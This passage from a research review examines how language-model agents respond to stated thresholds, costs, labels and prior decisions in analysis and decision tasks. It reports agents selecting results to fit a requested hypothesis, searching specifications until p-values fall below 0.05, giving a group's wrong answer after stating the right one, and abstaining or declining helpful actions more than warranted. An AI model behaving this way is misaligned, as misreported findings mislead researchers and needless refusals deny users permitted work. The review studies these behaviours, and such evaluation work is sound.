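Some sequences of returns occurred more than once in this experiment's samples because Liu built the random shocks from a limited pool of real data. Some of Terra's models exploited the repeats, in 17 optimistic, 19 neutral and 5 sceptical runs. When Liu recounted these runs in the way least favourable to the effect, Terra's gap fell from 53 points to 42, with an interval of 34 to 51. The direction of the effect did not change, but its size is less certain.

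Other studies have told agents what the analyst believes, a hint that carries much less evidence. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), agents analysed survey data on whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent's instructions included a short paragraph describing it as someone with pro- or anti-immigration views. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to report results that matched the view they were given.

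Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the experiment with corrected data and found much the same thing with Sonnet 4.6. Of the analyses that passed a review of their methods, 13 of 18 by anti-immigration agents showed a significant negative effect, and 9 of 19 by pro-immigration agents showed a significant positive one. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, no agent reported a significant result in the direction of its assigned view.

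Liu's models are also recent, and they responded strongly to a claim about earlier research. Newer models may discount an analyst's opinion but still treat a report of past findings as evidence. The two studies used different tasks and models, however, so this explanation is only a possibility.

### Asking for a positive result

The 5% sentence pushed the agents towards fewer findings. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) tested instructions that pushed the other way on the same question, whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They ran Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two agents that write and run their own analysis code, 20 times each under ordinary instructions. In another 20 runs each, they told the agents to explore various defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis that it does.

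Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs under the ordinary instructions and in 18 of 20 under the confirmatory ones. For Codex, the count rose only from 3 to 5. Claude Code's conclusions changed even though its estimates were roughly the same under both sets of instructions. The share of its estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

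Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this to Claude Code leaving out its decision rule, a statement in advance of which results would count as support. Under the ordinary instructions, 10 of its 20 conclusions quoted such a rule from the plan, but under the confirmatory ones only 2 did. Twelve of the confirmatory plans contained no rule. Since 18 of the 20 confirmatory runs found support, at least 10 of the 12 without a rule must have done so, but so must at least 6 of the 8 with one. The omission therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers found only three runs in which Claude Code had loosened a criterion.

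In the same study, an instruction that only stated the analyst's belief had much less effect. It raised supportive verdicts from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, which could easily be chance. The human experiments showed a similar difference between stating a hypothesis and openly asking for a result. When Claude Code responded to the open request, it was also obeying an explicit instruction, so its response provides little evidence of how agents react to hints. The response does show that a verdict can change while the statistics behind it stay almost the same. Researchers who recorded only verdicts could not distinguish this from a change in the analysis.

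Gunsilius and colleagues also found signs that agents apply the 5% standard without being given it. They gave GPT-6 Luna the data from David Card and Alan Krueger's well-known study of minimum wages and fast-food employment, and asked for the "most statistically compelling finding" among the analyses that could be justified. They repeated this on 3,000 random subsets of the restaurants. Luna's reported p-values bunched just below 0.05. Most of the bunching came from Luna's search through different specifications, including different measures of employment. Luna chose a given measure at least twice as often when that measure gave the most significant result.

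A request for compelling evidence does not specify a threshold of 0.05 rather than 0.03 or 0.08. In the simulated employment trials, where the instructions set no significance level, Luna still led with a result at p ≤ 0.05 in 97 of 99 usable reports. Luna probably learned this threshold from training text, since 5% is the usual standard in published research. It is therefore hard to test whether an agent uses the number in its instructions when that number is 5%, because the agent may have used 5% anyway.

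Not every agent searched for significance in this way. On the restaurant data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 openly declined to lead with the most compelling result in 97% of its runs, and it chose its analysis equally often whether or not the result was favourable. But on the simulated employment trials, it led with a significant result 74% of the time, although there were no real effects.

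## Do models apply a confidence or cost threshold case by case?

An agent may use a 5% standard out of habit, so a better test uses unconventional thresholds, varies them, and records the strength of the evidence in each case. Researchers have done some or all of this in four experiments with language models, with prompts that range from stating a percentage to mentioning no threshold.

### Measuring confidence before mentioning a threshold

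Kumaran and colleagues divide a decision to abstain into two stages. The model first forms an answer, along with some degree of confidence in it. It then applies a policy, which compares this confidence with a threshold and settles whether the model answers or abstains. In its simplest form, the policy is

P(abstain) = σ((T − C) / k)

where T is the threshold, C is the model's confidence and k sets how gradual the change is. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and σ(0) is one half. When k is close to zero, the model abstains on every question below the threshold and answers every question above it. A larger k allows some abstentions above the threshold and some answers below it.

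An instruction to abstain below 70% confidence should change only T, but it could also change C. After reading a demanding threshold, a model may become less sure of its answers, or it may report a confidence that fits the decision it is about to make, as the agents in Liu's experiment may have done.

This is why Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence in an earlier run, with no threshold and no way to abstain. For GPT-4o, abstention correlated about equally with the threshold (0.63) and with the earlier confidence scores (−0.69), as we should expect if the two are separate inputs to the decision. When the scores came from the same run as the threshold, the correlation with confidence strengthened to −0.91 and the correlation with the threshold fell to 0.11. A researcher with only these later scores would conclude that confidence explained nearly everything, although those scores partly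 reflected the decision itself.

If an agent's earlier confidence scores still predict which questions it skips, that is strong evidence that it is genuinely sensitive to the threshold, because an agent that reacted only to how demanding the number sounds would skip questions regardless of those scores. GPT-4o's abstentions did follow the scores, over 11,000 trials. The model could instead have been skipping questions that merely looked hard, so the researchers also tested whether abstention depended on a question's difficulty, its topic, or how easily a Wikipedia search found relevant text. Confidence and the threshold had effects of similar size, each about five times as large as that of the strongest of these other factors.

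The researchers also changed confidence directly in Gemma 3 27B using activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity as it processes a prompt. They built the pattern from the difference between 25 questions on which Gemma was confident and 25 on which it was not, then applied it to 500 other questions. The abstention rate ranged from 66.5% under the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. They estimated that about two thirds of this effect came from the change in confidence and about a quarter from a change in policy.

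But the prompt in the steering experiment contained no number. It told the model to be very careful, warned that some questions might have no correct answer (they all had one), and added that it was better to be safe than sorry. When GPT-4o received this prompt without any steering, it abstained on 56.6% of questions, and its earlier confidence again predicted which ones. It behaved roughly as if it had a threshold of 77%. A general instruction to be cautious can also make a model withhold its less certain answers first, which means selective abstention doesn't show that a model is using a stated number. The evidence for that has to come from varying the number.

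### How closely did behaviour match the stated number?

GPT-4o abstains half the time when the stated threshold is roughly 1.8 × C − 97.6, where C is its confidence in per cent. An agent that followed the rule exactly would switch to abstaining where the threshold equals its confidence. GPT-4o's fitted switching point is about 10% when its confidence is 60% and about 82% when it is fully confident, so it was too cautious at every level.

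GPT-4o's abstention rate also rose gradually with the stated threshold, rather than jumping at a cut-off. For a question where the model was 80% confident, the fitted curve predicts that it abstains about 18% of the time at a threshold of 0%, where the rule never calls for abstaining. This rises to about 75% at a threshold of 80% and 85% at 100%.

The factor of 1.8, which Kumaran and colleagues call the scale, is the number of points of threshold that one extra point of confidence offsets. The scale would be 1 for an agent that followed the rule exactly and 0 for one that responded to the threshold but ignored its own confidence. It would grow without limit for an agent that ignored the threshold. The values were 1.80 for GPT-4o, 1.49 for Qwen 80B, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma. None is near zero, which counts against pure demand compliance in all four models. The analysis leaves out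 a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because that model abstained on only 4% of questions under the cautious prompt.

The gap between GPT-4o's confidence and its switching point may be only partly a failure to follow the rule. The prompt told the model to rate its own confidence silently, while the researchers inferred confidence from the probabilities it gave to the answers. When they asked the models in a separate step to rate their confidence in words, these ratings correlated only about 0.3 to 0.4 with the inferred scores, and each measure independently helped predict abstention. GPT-4o may therefore have applied the stated threshold correctly to its own, lower estimate. The prompt also described abstaining as asking an all-knowing model for advice and set no penalty for it, so abstaining often was reasonable.

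### Deriving a threshold from costs

A prompt can state what mistakes cost instead of stating a threshold, and leave the agent to work out the cut-off. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, set this out for an agent that makes a prediction and then either acts on it or escalates the case to a person. Escalating always costs c_l, the value of the person's time. Acting costs nothing if the prediction is right and c_w if it is wrong. If the agent is right with probability p, the expected cost of acting is (1 − p)c_w. Escalating is cheaper when

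c_l < (1 − p)c_w

Dividing both sides by c_w and rearranging gives p < 1 − c_l/c_w. The optimal threshold is therefore

τ* = 1 − c_l/c_w

Suppose that escalating costs 1 and an error costs 5. Then τ* = 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. If the agent has a 90% chance of being right, acting has an expected cost of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which is less than 1, so the agent should act. At 70%, the expected cost of acting is 1.5, so the agent should escalate. At 80%, both options have an expected cost of 1. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so costs of 10 and 50 give the same threshold.

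The formula assumes that the agent's estimate of p is correct. An agent that overestimates its chances by ten percentage points and applies a threshold of 0.8 will start acting when its true chance is 0.7, so it behaves the same as a well-calibrated agent with a threshold of 0.7. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju dealt with this by supplying the evidence. Each case included a sentence on how accurate a simple statistical model was on cases of that kind, for example that 91% of loan applicants with a credit score above 700 were approved. The cases came from records of hotel bookings, loan applications, film ratings and Wikipedia comments, with 250 scenarios in most conditions.

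The researchers first recorded the accuracy at which eight models switched from escalating to acting when the prompt mentioned no costs. GPT-5-mini switched at 53%, Qwen3.5-9B at 56%, Qwen3.5-397B at 81%, Mistral Small 24B at 85%, GPT-5-nano at 91% and Llama 4 Maverick at 92%. Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B escalated so often that their fitted escalation rate was still above one half at 100% accuracy. All eight models escalated less as accuracy rose, so they all used the evidence to some degree. No threshold is correct until someone specifies the costs, so none of these switching points is a mistake. But the defaults vary widely, with GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano almost 40 points apart despite coming from the same developer, and an evaluator who doesn't measure them can easily misread what a label has changed.

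They then told two of the models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, which implies a confidence threshold of 75%. They also varied how much the models reasoned before deciding. The table shows the share of decisions that matched the 75% threshold.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning, no costs stated | 61.9% | 73.2% |
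| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen, the cost sentence had almost no effect unless the model also reasoned at length. GPT-5-mini improved with either the cost sentence or longer reasoning, and improved most with both. It always reasons a little, because OpenAI does not let users turn reasoning off. Reasoning probably helps because the model must convert a cost ratio into a cut-off before using it, which takes a few steps of arithmetic.

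These results are weaker evidence of sensitivity to costs than they may seem. The two models were the ones that acted most readily by default, with switching points of 53% and 56%, so they could move closer to the optimum of 75% by escalating more. A model that took the cost sentence as a general warning about errors would also have improved. Llama 4 Maverick would have been a better test because its default of 92% is above the optimum. Following the costs would require it to escalate less, while a general warning about errors would probably lead it to escalate more. Testing several cost ratios would also have helped, but the prompting experiment used only one.

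DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers showing how to take the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. The ratios ran from 2 to 50, which implies thresholds from 50% to 98%. The trained model made the right choice in at least 98% of cases in every dataset, including the film ratings, which were not part of its training. General caution could not produce this result, because the correct threshold changed with the ratio.

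The researchers then removed the accuracy sentence from the prompts. The model did the same arithmetic with made-up accuracies, usually between 75% and 85%, and its score fell to about 84%. At a cost ratio of 4, where the exact accuracy matters most, it made the right choice only 48% to 68% of the time. The trained model had therefore been using the stated accuracy, and it still applied the rule without it. The test used the same six ratios as the training, so it is unclear how the model would handle a new ratio.

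### Slopes and crossing points

Both experiments so far used a probability of being right. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead computed how much good an action would do and tested how 44 open models responded to it. Their questions describe something in an abnormal state, such as a very dry room, and ask whether using a certain tool would be wise. The prompt gives no threshold or cost.

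Each question has a state, which is a whole number with zero as normal, and a tool that moves it up or down by one to three steps. A fixed rule scores the question as the state's distance from normal before the action minus its distance afterwards. A very dry room is at −2, so a humidifier that adds two steps brings it to 0 and scores 2 − 0 = +2. An industrial dehumidifier that removes three steps takes the same room to −5 and scores 2 − 5 = −3. The right answer is yes whenever the score is above zero.

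| | Very dry room (−2) | Dangerously wet room (+3) |
|---|---|---|
| Humidifier (adds 2) | +2, yes | −2, no |
| Industrial dehumidifier (removes 3) | −3, no | +3, yes |

All four questions require the same knowledge of what the tools do. A model that simply associates humidifiers with good outcomes gets one of the two humidifier questions wrong.

For each model, the researchers fitted a curve to its answers over 1,880 such questions:

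P(yes) = σ(a(U − m))

Here U is the score, a is the slope and m is the crossing point, the score at which the model answers yes half the time. The slope corresponds to discrimination (d′), since a steep curve means the model answers yes much more often to helpful actions than to harmful ones. The crossing point corresponds to the criterion (c), and a positive value means the model answers yes less often than the rule warrants.

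Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-27B have almost the same slope (0.58 and 0.57) but very different crossing points (0.14 and 2.68). The fitted curve for Qwen3-32B predicts yes 75% of the time at a score of +2 and 22% at −2. For Qwen3.5-27B, it predicts yes 40% of the time at +2 and 6% at −2. The two models separate good actions from bad ones about equally well, but Qwen3.5-27B approves both far less often.

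With reasoning switched off, models were usually reluctant. Dong and colleagues could estimate the crossing point well for 21 models, and it was positive for 18 of them. The exact values are uncertain because nine of the 21 never answered yes more than half the time at any score, so the researchers had to estimate their crossing points by extending the curve. They therefore rely only on the sign and ranking of the crossing points.

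The curve also obscures the pattern of the responses. The typical model said yes to about 15% of harmful actions and a little under half of helpful ones, with little difference between slightly and very helpful actions. That small difference is reasonable, since yes is the correct answer to both. But models accepted actions that overshot and left things no better, such as an ice bath for someone who is slightly hot, almost as often as helpful ones. To test a threshold such as "act only if the benefit is at least 2", an evaluator would first have to check that the model can tell a benefit of 1 from a benefit of 3, because these answers don't show that it can.

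Some of the apparent reluctance came from a bias toward answering "no". The researchers tested this in 16 models by reversing the question, for instance by asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" meant approval. Suppose a model's crossing point is +3 under the original wording and −3 under the reversed one, both measured on the same scale of approving the action. The average, 0, is its real threshold on the evidence, and the bias toward "no" shifts the crossing point by 3 in either direction. In four models, including Qwen3.5-27B, this bias accounted for most or all of the apparent caution. The other twelve were still cautious after the bias was removed.

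### What moved the slope and the crossing point?

Within most model families, larger models had steeper slopes. Size did not determine the crossing point, which was +2.18 in one 24-billion-parameter release of Mistral Small and −1.10 in another. Letting models reason before answering raised the slope in four models, all with four billion parameters or fewer. In larger models, reasoning mainly moved the crossing point closer to zero, by about one unit in Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, though three others changed little or not at all.

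To move the crossing point, Dong and colleagues also steered four models towards saying yes, then trained an ordinary copy of each to give the same answers as its steered version. In Qwen3-8B, the crossing point fell from 2.33 to −2.11, while the slope rose from 0.47 to 0.55, a change within the margin of error. The other three models also moved towards yes without a significant change in slope, although the shift in Gemma 3 12B's crossing point was only borderline significant. Steering by a random pattern of the same size had little effect. Training on the correct answers raised the slope by 0.5 to 1.2 and brought the crossing point close to zero.

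The steering pattern contains no threshold value and no information about any particular question, yet it made models more willing to approve actions while leaving their discrimination roughly intact. A word such as "strict" in a labelled threshold might have the opposite effect, making models uniformly less willing to approve actions. This would produce the ambiguous result described earlier, a higher criterion with unchanged discrimination.

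A model's reluctance on these questions is also a poor guide to its reluctance elsewhere, so evaluators should not assume that an agent that is cautious in one task will be cautious in another. Across 18 models, the slope correlated at about 0.7 with discrimination on three of four other tests of when to act, but the crossing point had no consistent relation to the criterion on those tests.

### Rejecting an offer for 40 points

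In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing, so a responder who cares only about points should accept any offer. People often reject low offers anyway, and the threshold usually cited is about a third of the total. Because this result is famous, the game is a good test of recall, one of the four explanations for threshold-following described earlier.

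In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) changed the game so that a responder who rejects an offer receives 40 points. The prompt does not specify which offers to reject, but the responder now earns more by rejecting any offer below 40. Bin Tareaf tested twelve small open models on fixed offers (10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50 points) in both versions of the game, with twenty games at each offer.

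The experiment needed a fixed series of offers because most offers get the same response whether a model recalls the human boundary or compares the offer with 40. Either way, the model rejects 20 points and accepts 50. The responses differ only for offers between about 30 and 40. In an earlier version of the experiment, the models made their own offers, and seven of the nine models examined never faced an offer in that range.

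Only R1-Distill put its threshold where the payoffs required. It rejected offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 and above. Two models moved their thresholds part of the way, including Qwen3-14B, which went from 25 to 33. Two moved theirs in the wrong direction, and three did not change theirs. Another three showed no clear threshold in the changed game. One of these, Qwen3-8B, accepted every offer in both versions, taking 10 points when it could have had 40.

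The remaining model, Qwen3-32B, had no threshold in the ordinary game. In the changed game, where rejecting earned 40 points, it rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, earning 7 and 3 points less than if it had rejected them. A model comparing offers with 40 would have no reason to switch between 30 and 33. The published human boundary lies there, so Bin Tareaf treats this as the clearest case of a memorised threshold. The general reasoning is sound, because if the threshold is at the familiar human value even though the payoffs have changed, the payoffs cannot explain it.

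It is less clear whether Qwen3-32B's threshold was memorised from human play. A model that had memorised how people play should show the human threshold in the ordinary game too, and Qwen3-32B did not. Its threshold might instead be an incomplete adjustment to the new payoffs that happened to stop near a third, much like Qwen3-14B's move to 33. It might also reflect a general idea of fairness learned from many kinds of text. A second version in which rejection gave 60 points would help separate these explanations, because a memorised threshold would stay near 33 while an incomplete adjustment would probably rise.

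R1-Distill was the only model in the group trained to reason at length, and Bin Tareaf switched off the optional reasoning mode in the Qwen3 models. R1-Distill's success fits the finding that GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-9B used stated costs best when they reasoned. But one small model is weak evidence, and the paper presents the point as exploratory.

The average rejection rate would have hidden most of these differences. Six of the nine offers are below 40, so a model that rejects everything chooses the better-paying action for all six without comparing anything. Two models, Qwen1.5 and Gemma 2, rejected nearly every offer in the ordinary game, where accepting always pays.

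### Openness and tracking compared

| Experiment | What the prompt stated | How well decisions tracked the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues | The threshold itself, from 0% to 100% | Abstention depended on both the number and earlier confidence, but GPT-4o usually answered only when its confidence was well above the stated number |
| DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju | The ratio of the costs, which implies 75% | 64% and 76% of decisions matched, rising to 79% and 87% with more reasoning |
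| Bin Tareaf | The payoff for rejecting, which implies 40 points | One model of twelve put its threshold in the right place |
| Dong and colleagues | No threshold or cost | 18 of 21 models said yes less often than the rule warrants |

Models seem to track a threshold better when the prompt states it more explicitly, but the comparison is rough because the experiments used different tasks, models and measures of success. The models in the bargaining study were small, and all the models were smaller or older than the commercial agents in Liu's experiment.

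Stating the threshold openly also has a drawback for the evaluator, because a prompt that says to abstain below 90% reveals that the evaluator expects many abstentions. Good tracking of the threshold in that setting therefore needs a further check, which the earlier confidence scores provide. A payoff of 40 points for rejecting an offer reveals much less about what the evaluator hopes to see, so R1-Distill's switch at 40 is harder to explain as an attempt to please. None of the four experiments combined the two safeguards by measuring confidence in advance, then changing only the costs and leaving the model to work out the best action.

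## Does a label change decisions when the evidence stays the same?

The experiments on confidence and cost thresholds changed what the agent ought to do, so any change in its decisions was partly justified. Other experiments come closer to changing only the words around the evidence. They vary, for example, the name of an experiment, the decisions recorded on earlier cases, the wording and source of a rule, or an applicant's personal story.

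### Naming the experiment

PsyAgentBench is a set of classic psychology experiments adapted for language models. Joy Bose, an independent researcher, built it and reports the results in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*. The benchmark runs each task with the experiment named or unnamed, and with textbook or invented content.

In the Asch task, five scripted participants write the same wrong answer into a shared transcript before the model gives its own. People follow the group in about 37% of such trials. The table shows how often three open-weight models (which anyone can download) did so, based on 120 trials per figure.

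| Followed the group | Textbook task, unnamed | Textbook task, named | Invented task, unnamed | Invented task, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 0.8% |

Without the name, all three models ignored the group. With the name, the two Llama models still did, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B usually followed the group. When it did, it stated the correct line length and then gave the group's answer anyway.

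Recall of the published experiment explains only part of this. An agent that only remembered Asch's lines would have no reason to conform when matching strings of invented symbols, yet nearly half of the effect remained. Copying the human results faithfully would also have given a figure closer to 37% than to 83%. The model's answers seem to follow the expected direction of the result but exaggerate its size.

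But a model may have read "conformity" in the task's name as an instruction to conform. Bose raises this possibility but has not yet run the condition that would test it, in which the prompt gives the task the wrong name.

The framing experiment, another of the five tasks, is harder to explain this way. People in such experiments choose a certain outcome over a gamble about 50 percentage points more often when the text describes lives saved than when it describes the same outcomes as lives lost. gpt-oss-120B showed a gap of only 2 points when the prompt did not name the experiment, but 62 points on the textbook scenario and 79 on the invented one when it did. The word "framing" contains no instruction to gamble when outcomes are described as losses, and the model sees only one version at a time, so to produce the gap it must draw on the usual results of such experiments. The model was probably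 not repeating a memorised figure, since the gap was larger on the invented scenario, although Bose used only one scenario of each kind.

The name did not always produce the result seen in people. In the sunk cost task, people are about 35 points more likely to continue a failing project if they have already spent money on it. For gpt-oss-120B, the difference never exceeded 2 points, with or without the name. The model acted on the information in the prompt that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it was cheaper.

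The name also had little effect in the anchoring task, which tests whether an arbitrary number pulls an estimate towards it. On general-knowledge questions, the number had no effect on gpt-oss-120B's estimates. On questions about invented quantities, the model nearly copied the number, scoring 0.95 without the name and 1.01 with it, where 1 means a full copy. This may not be a bias, because the number was the only information the model had.

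The fifth task asked the model to divide points between members of its own group and another group. The name raised gpt-oss-120B's refusal rate from 14% to 24% when the groups were based on a preference for real painters, but lowered it from 19% to 10% when the groups were invented and assigned by coin toss. Any measure of favouritism in this task therefore leaves out a different share of responses in each condition.

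A sentence about personality could also change the effect of a name. When the prompt described the agent as warm, cooperative and fond of group harmony, Llama 3.3 70B followed the group in 46% of named textbook trials but 4% of named invented ones, which looks much more like recall. With the same sentence, gpt-oss-120B followed the group in 97% of the named textbook trials and 86% of the named invented ones. The comparison is imperfect because the Llama models sometimes failed the invented task even with no group present, and because the personality sentence is close to an instruction to agree.

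These findings come from one author, and only the Asch task covered more than one model. Bose reports confidence intervals but no formal tests that account for repeated use of the same items. The jump from 0% to 83% is too large for this omission to matter much, but it appeared in gpt-oss-120B and not in the two Llama models.

### Recorded decisions on past cases

Deployed agents are more likely to see records of earlier decisions than the name of an experiment. For example, a company might show an agent three similar refund requests and the staff's decision on each. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when only the recorded decisions change.

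In one case, a customer wants a refund for a game bought nine days earlier and played for three hours, because an update removed a mode that the shop had advertised. The policy guarantees refunds only for games played for less than two hours and leaves other requests to discretion. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was shown this request with three past cases that differed from it in only a few details. The model approved the request in none of six attempts when all three past cases were marked "deny", and in six of six when they were marked "approve".

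The researchers chose 65 requests that were close calls for DeepSeek, under paraphrases of nine public policies. Switching the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 41.7 percentage points (95% interval 31 to 52) and GPT-5.6 Luna's by 32.7. On 34 requests under policies written for fictional organisations, the rise was 53.7 points for DeepSeek, 31.2 for Luna and 30.9 for Claude Haiku 5.5. In a separate comparison, the rise for DeepSeek was 38 points when it reasoned before deciding and 55 when it did not.

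Each request had two sets of past cases, one whose facts justified approval under the policy and one whose facts justified denial. The table shows DeepSeek's approval rates on the public policies.

| Decision recorded on the past cases | Facts merit approval | Facts merit denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Recorded denials had about twice the effect of recorded approvals. Compared with past cases that showed no decision, "deny" lowered approval by 28 and 31 points in the two columns, while "approve" raised it by 11 and 14.

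The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When the cases were shown without decisions, DeepSeek's approval rate was 26 points lower beside cases that merited approval than beside cases that merited denial. A request may look weaker next to strong ones. The effect was about as large on requests that human annotators would have approved (25 points) as on those they would have denied (23 points), so it was not simply a correction of DeepSeek's mistakes.

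There is a good case for treating a recorded decision as legitimate precedent rather than a cue about the answer someone wants. When a policy leaves room for discretion, earlier decisions show how an organisation uses it, and treating similar customers alike is a reasonable aim. Switching the decisions in the past cases moved DeepSeek's approval rate by 43 points when those cases were near-copies of the request, but by only 9 points when they were near-copies of a different request under the same policy. An agent that took three "approve" lines as a sign that the prompt's author wanted approvals should have responded to them in both conditions.

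The pattern in the table also fits a sensible use of precedent. Approval was highest when the company had approved weaker cases than the current one, and lowest when it had denied stronger ones. However, switching the past decisions changed approval by a similar amount in both columns (39 and 45 points), so the table could equally reflect two separate effects that add together.

On the other hand, the instructions told the model to apply the written criteria to the facts of the request, and the recorded decisions changed neither the criteria nor the facts. Many of the records were also wrong under the policy. In the game example, one past case involved a banned account, which forfeits any refund, but the model still accepted "approve" as the outcome. Human annotators judged 20 of the past cases from the policy alone, and every time they agreed with the decision the case author considered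 correct. A careful reviewer who noticed that the records broke the policy would give them less weight.

DeepSeek therefore seems to have treated the records as precedent without checking them. This is a different fault from demand compliance, because the agent need not have guessed what the evaluator hoped for. It is still a risk for evaluators, because a log of earlier rejections in the files for a "strict" run could lower approvals by itself.

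### The wording and source of a rule

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) changed the wording of the rule itself, which studies of recorded decisions do not do. Twelve models each acted as a purchasing assistant and recommended one of five suppliers of printer toner. Three suppliers charged between $2,800 and $3,100. The other two held an environmental certificate, ISO 14001, but charged $5,200 and $5,800 and delivered more slowly. A note from the legal department mentioned a state regulation on purchases over $1,000, in one of three wordings. The table shows how often some of the models chose a certified supplier when the note mentioned no fine. The last row gives the averages of all twelve models' rates.

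| | Regulation "requires" certified suppliers | Regulation covers such purchases | Same, but "not mandatory" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 96% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 40% | 4% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 19% | 7% |
| Average of twelve models | 98% | 70% | 15% |

Okamoto and colleagues describe these as different framings of the same rule, but the wordings also differ in what they require of the company. The middle version mentions a regulation that the legal department wanted people to know about, but not what it requires. The last version explicitly allows any supplier, so an assistant that picks the cheapest one breaks no rule. Most of the drop from 98% to 15% is therefore what we should expect from a model that reads the note correctly. The differences between models in the middle column are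 more informative, because the note is vague and each model has to decide for itself what the regulation requires. Each figure is based on only 25 runs, so small differences mean little.

The researchers also changed single words. With no fine, Grok always chose a certified supplier when the regulation "expects" this, 8% of the time when it "recommends" this, and never when it "encourages" this. GPT-OSS-120B chose one every time under all seven verbs tested. These verbs also differ in meaning, though less than the three versions of the note. Grok's reading of "recommends" as optional is defensible, and so is GPT-OSS-120B's caution.

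The comparison of names for the penalty comes closest to showing a pure label effect, because only the noun changed while the amount and the description of the risk stayed the same. At the middle amount, Gemini chose a certified supplier in 64% of runs when the note called the payment a "fine" and in 28% when it called it a "charge". Okamoto and colleagues suggest that commercial language turns a prohibition into a price. But the rate was 60% for "surcharge", which is just as commercial, and 48% for "penalty". The gap between "fine" and "charge" is also the largest of several comparisons, so some of it may be due to chance.

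The source of the pressure also seemed to matter. Some prompts replaced the regulation with complaints from local community groups, coverage in a business journal, or a trend among competitors. When no prompt mentioned a penalty, the models chose certified suppliers in 94% of runs with the community complaints, 92% with the press coverage and 80% with the industry trend, compared with 69% with the government regulation. The wording of the prompts suggests a simpler explanation than models respecting community groups more than the law. The passage on community groups says that they criticised companies for not using certified suppliers and that management had brought it up, so it is clear which choice would please people. The vague note about the regulation doesn't indicate which choice is preferred. When the note did say what the regulation required, the average was 98%. The comparison therefore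 doesn't separate the effect of a norm's source from the effect of how clearly the prompt conveys it.

Instructions from inside the company had larger effects. Under the vague version of the note with no fine, about 70% of recommendations went to certified suppliers. A manager's message allowing any supplier cut this to about 17%, and a board policy on costs to about 5%.

The board policy set a decision standard for departments. They were to minimise costs, count fines as part of the total cost, and not let a fine override the saving when the expected fine was smaller than the extra price of complying. The cheapest certified supplier cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. With a fine of $2,400 and an audit described as unlikely, the expected fine is below $2,400, so the policy favours the uncertified supplier. With a fine of $7,200, the expected fine exceeds $2,400 once the chance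 of paying it is above one in three. The prompt described an audit as "likely" in this case, so the policy favours the certified supplier.

| Chose a certified supplier | Board policy, small fine | Board policy, large fine | No board policy, large fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8% | 88% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0% | 76% | 100% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0% | 53% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 4% | 96% |
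| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0% | 4% | 96% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0% | 4% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 87% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% | 92% |

GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen applied the policy roughly as written. The last five models did not. When there was a large fine and no board policy, they nearly always chose a certified supplier, but once the policy told them to minimise total cost, they nearly always chose the option with the higher expected cost. They appear to have read the policy as a general instruction to pick the lowest price. We would expect this from an agent that responds to the tone of a standard without working out what it implies. Okamoto and colleagues did not design the condition to test this, and the policy opens by calling cost efficiency the top priority, but gaps of around 90 points are too large to be noise from 25 runs.

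### Stories that changed almost nothing

Some changes of wording have no effect. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) had eight models decide nine cases under written rules. The cases involved grade appeals, loan applications and the order of treatment in an emergency department. In one case, the rules required a credit score of at least 680 and the applicant had 672. Some prompts added an emotional account of the applicant's hardship, and others added a neutral passage of about the same length on an unrelated subject.

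The approval rate was 0.1 percentage points lower with the emotional story than with the neutral text, with an interval from 1.7 points lower to 1.4 points higher. This difference is 0.003 in Cohen's h, a standard measure of the gap between two proportions. Chun and Elkins compare it with values of 0.3 to 0.8 in studies of people. At an approval rate of about one third, an h of 0.3 would be a gap of about 15 points. However, the human figures come from other tasks, some of which have no correct answer, and nobody gave these nine cases to people. The comparison is therefore weak support for the claim that models are a hundred times more robust than humans, even if the near-zero result for the models is solid.

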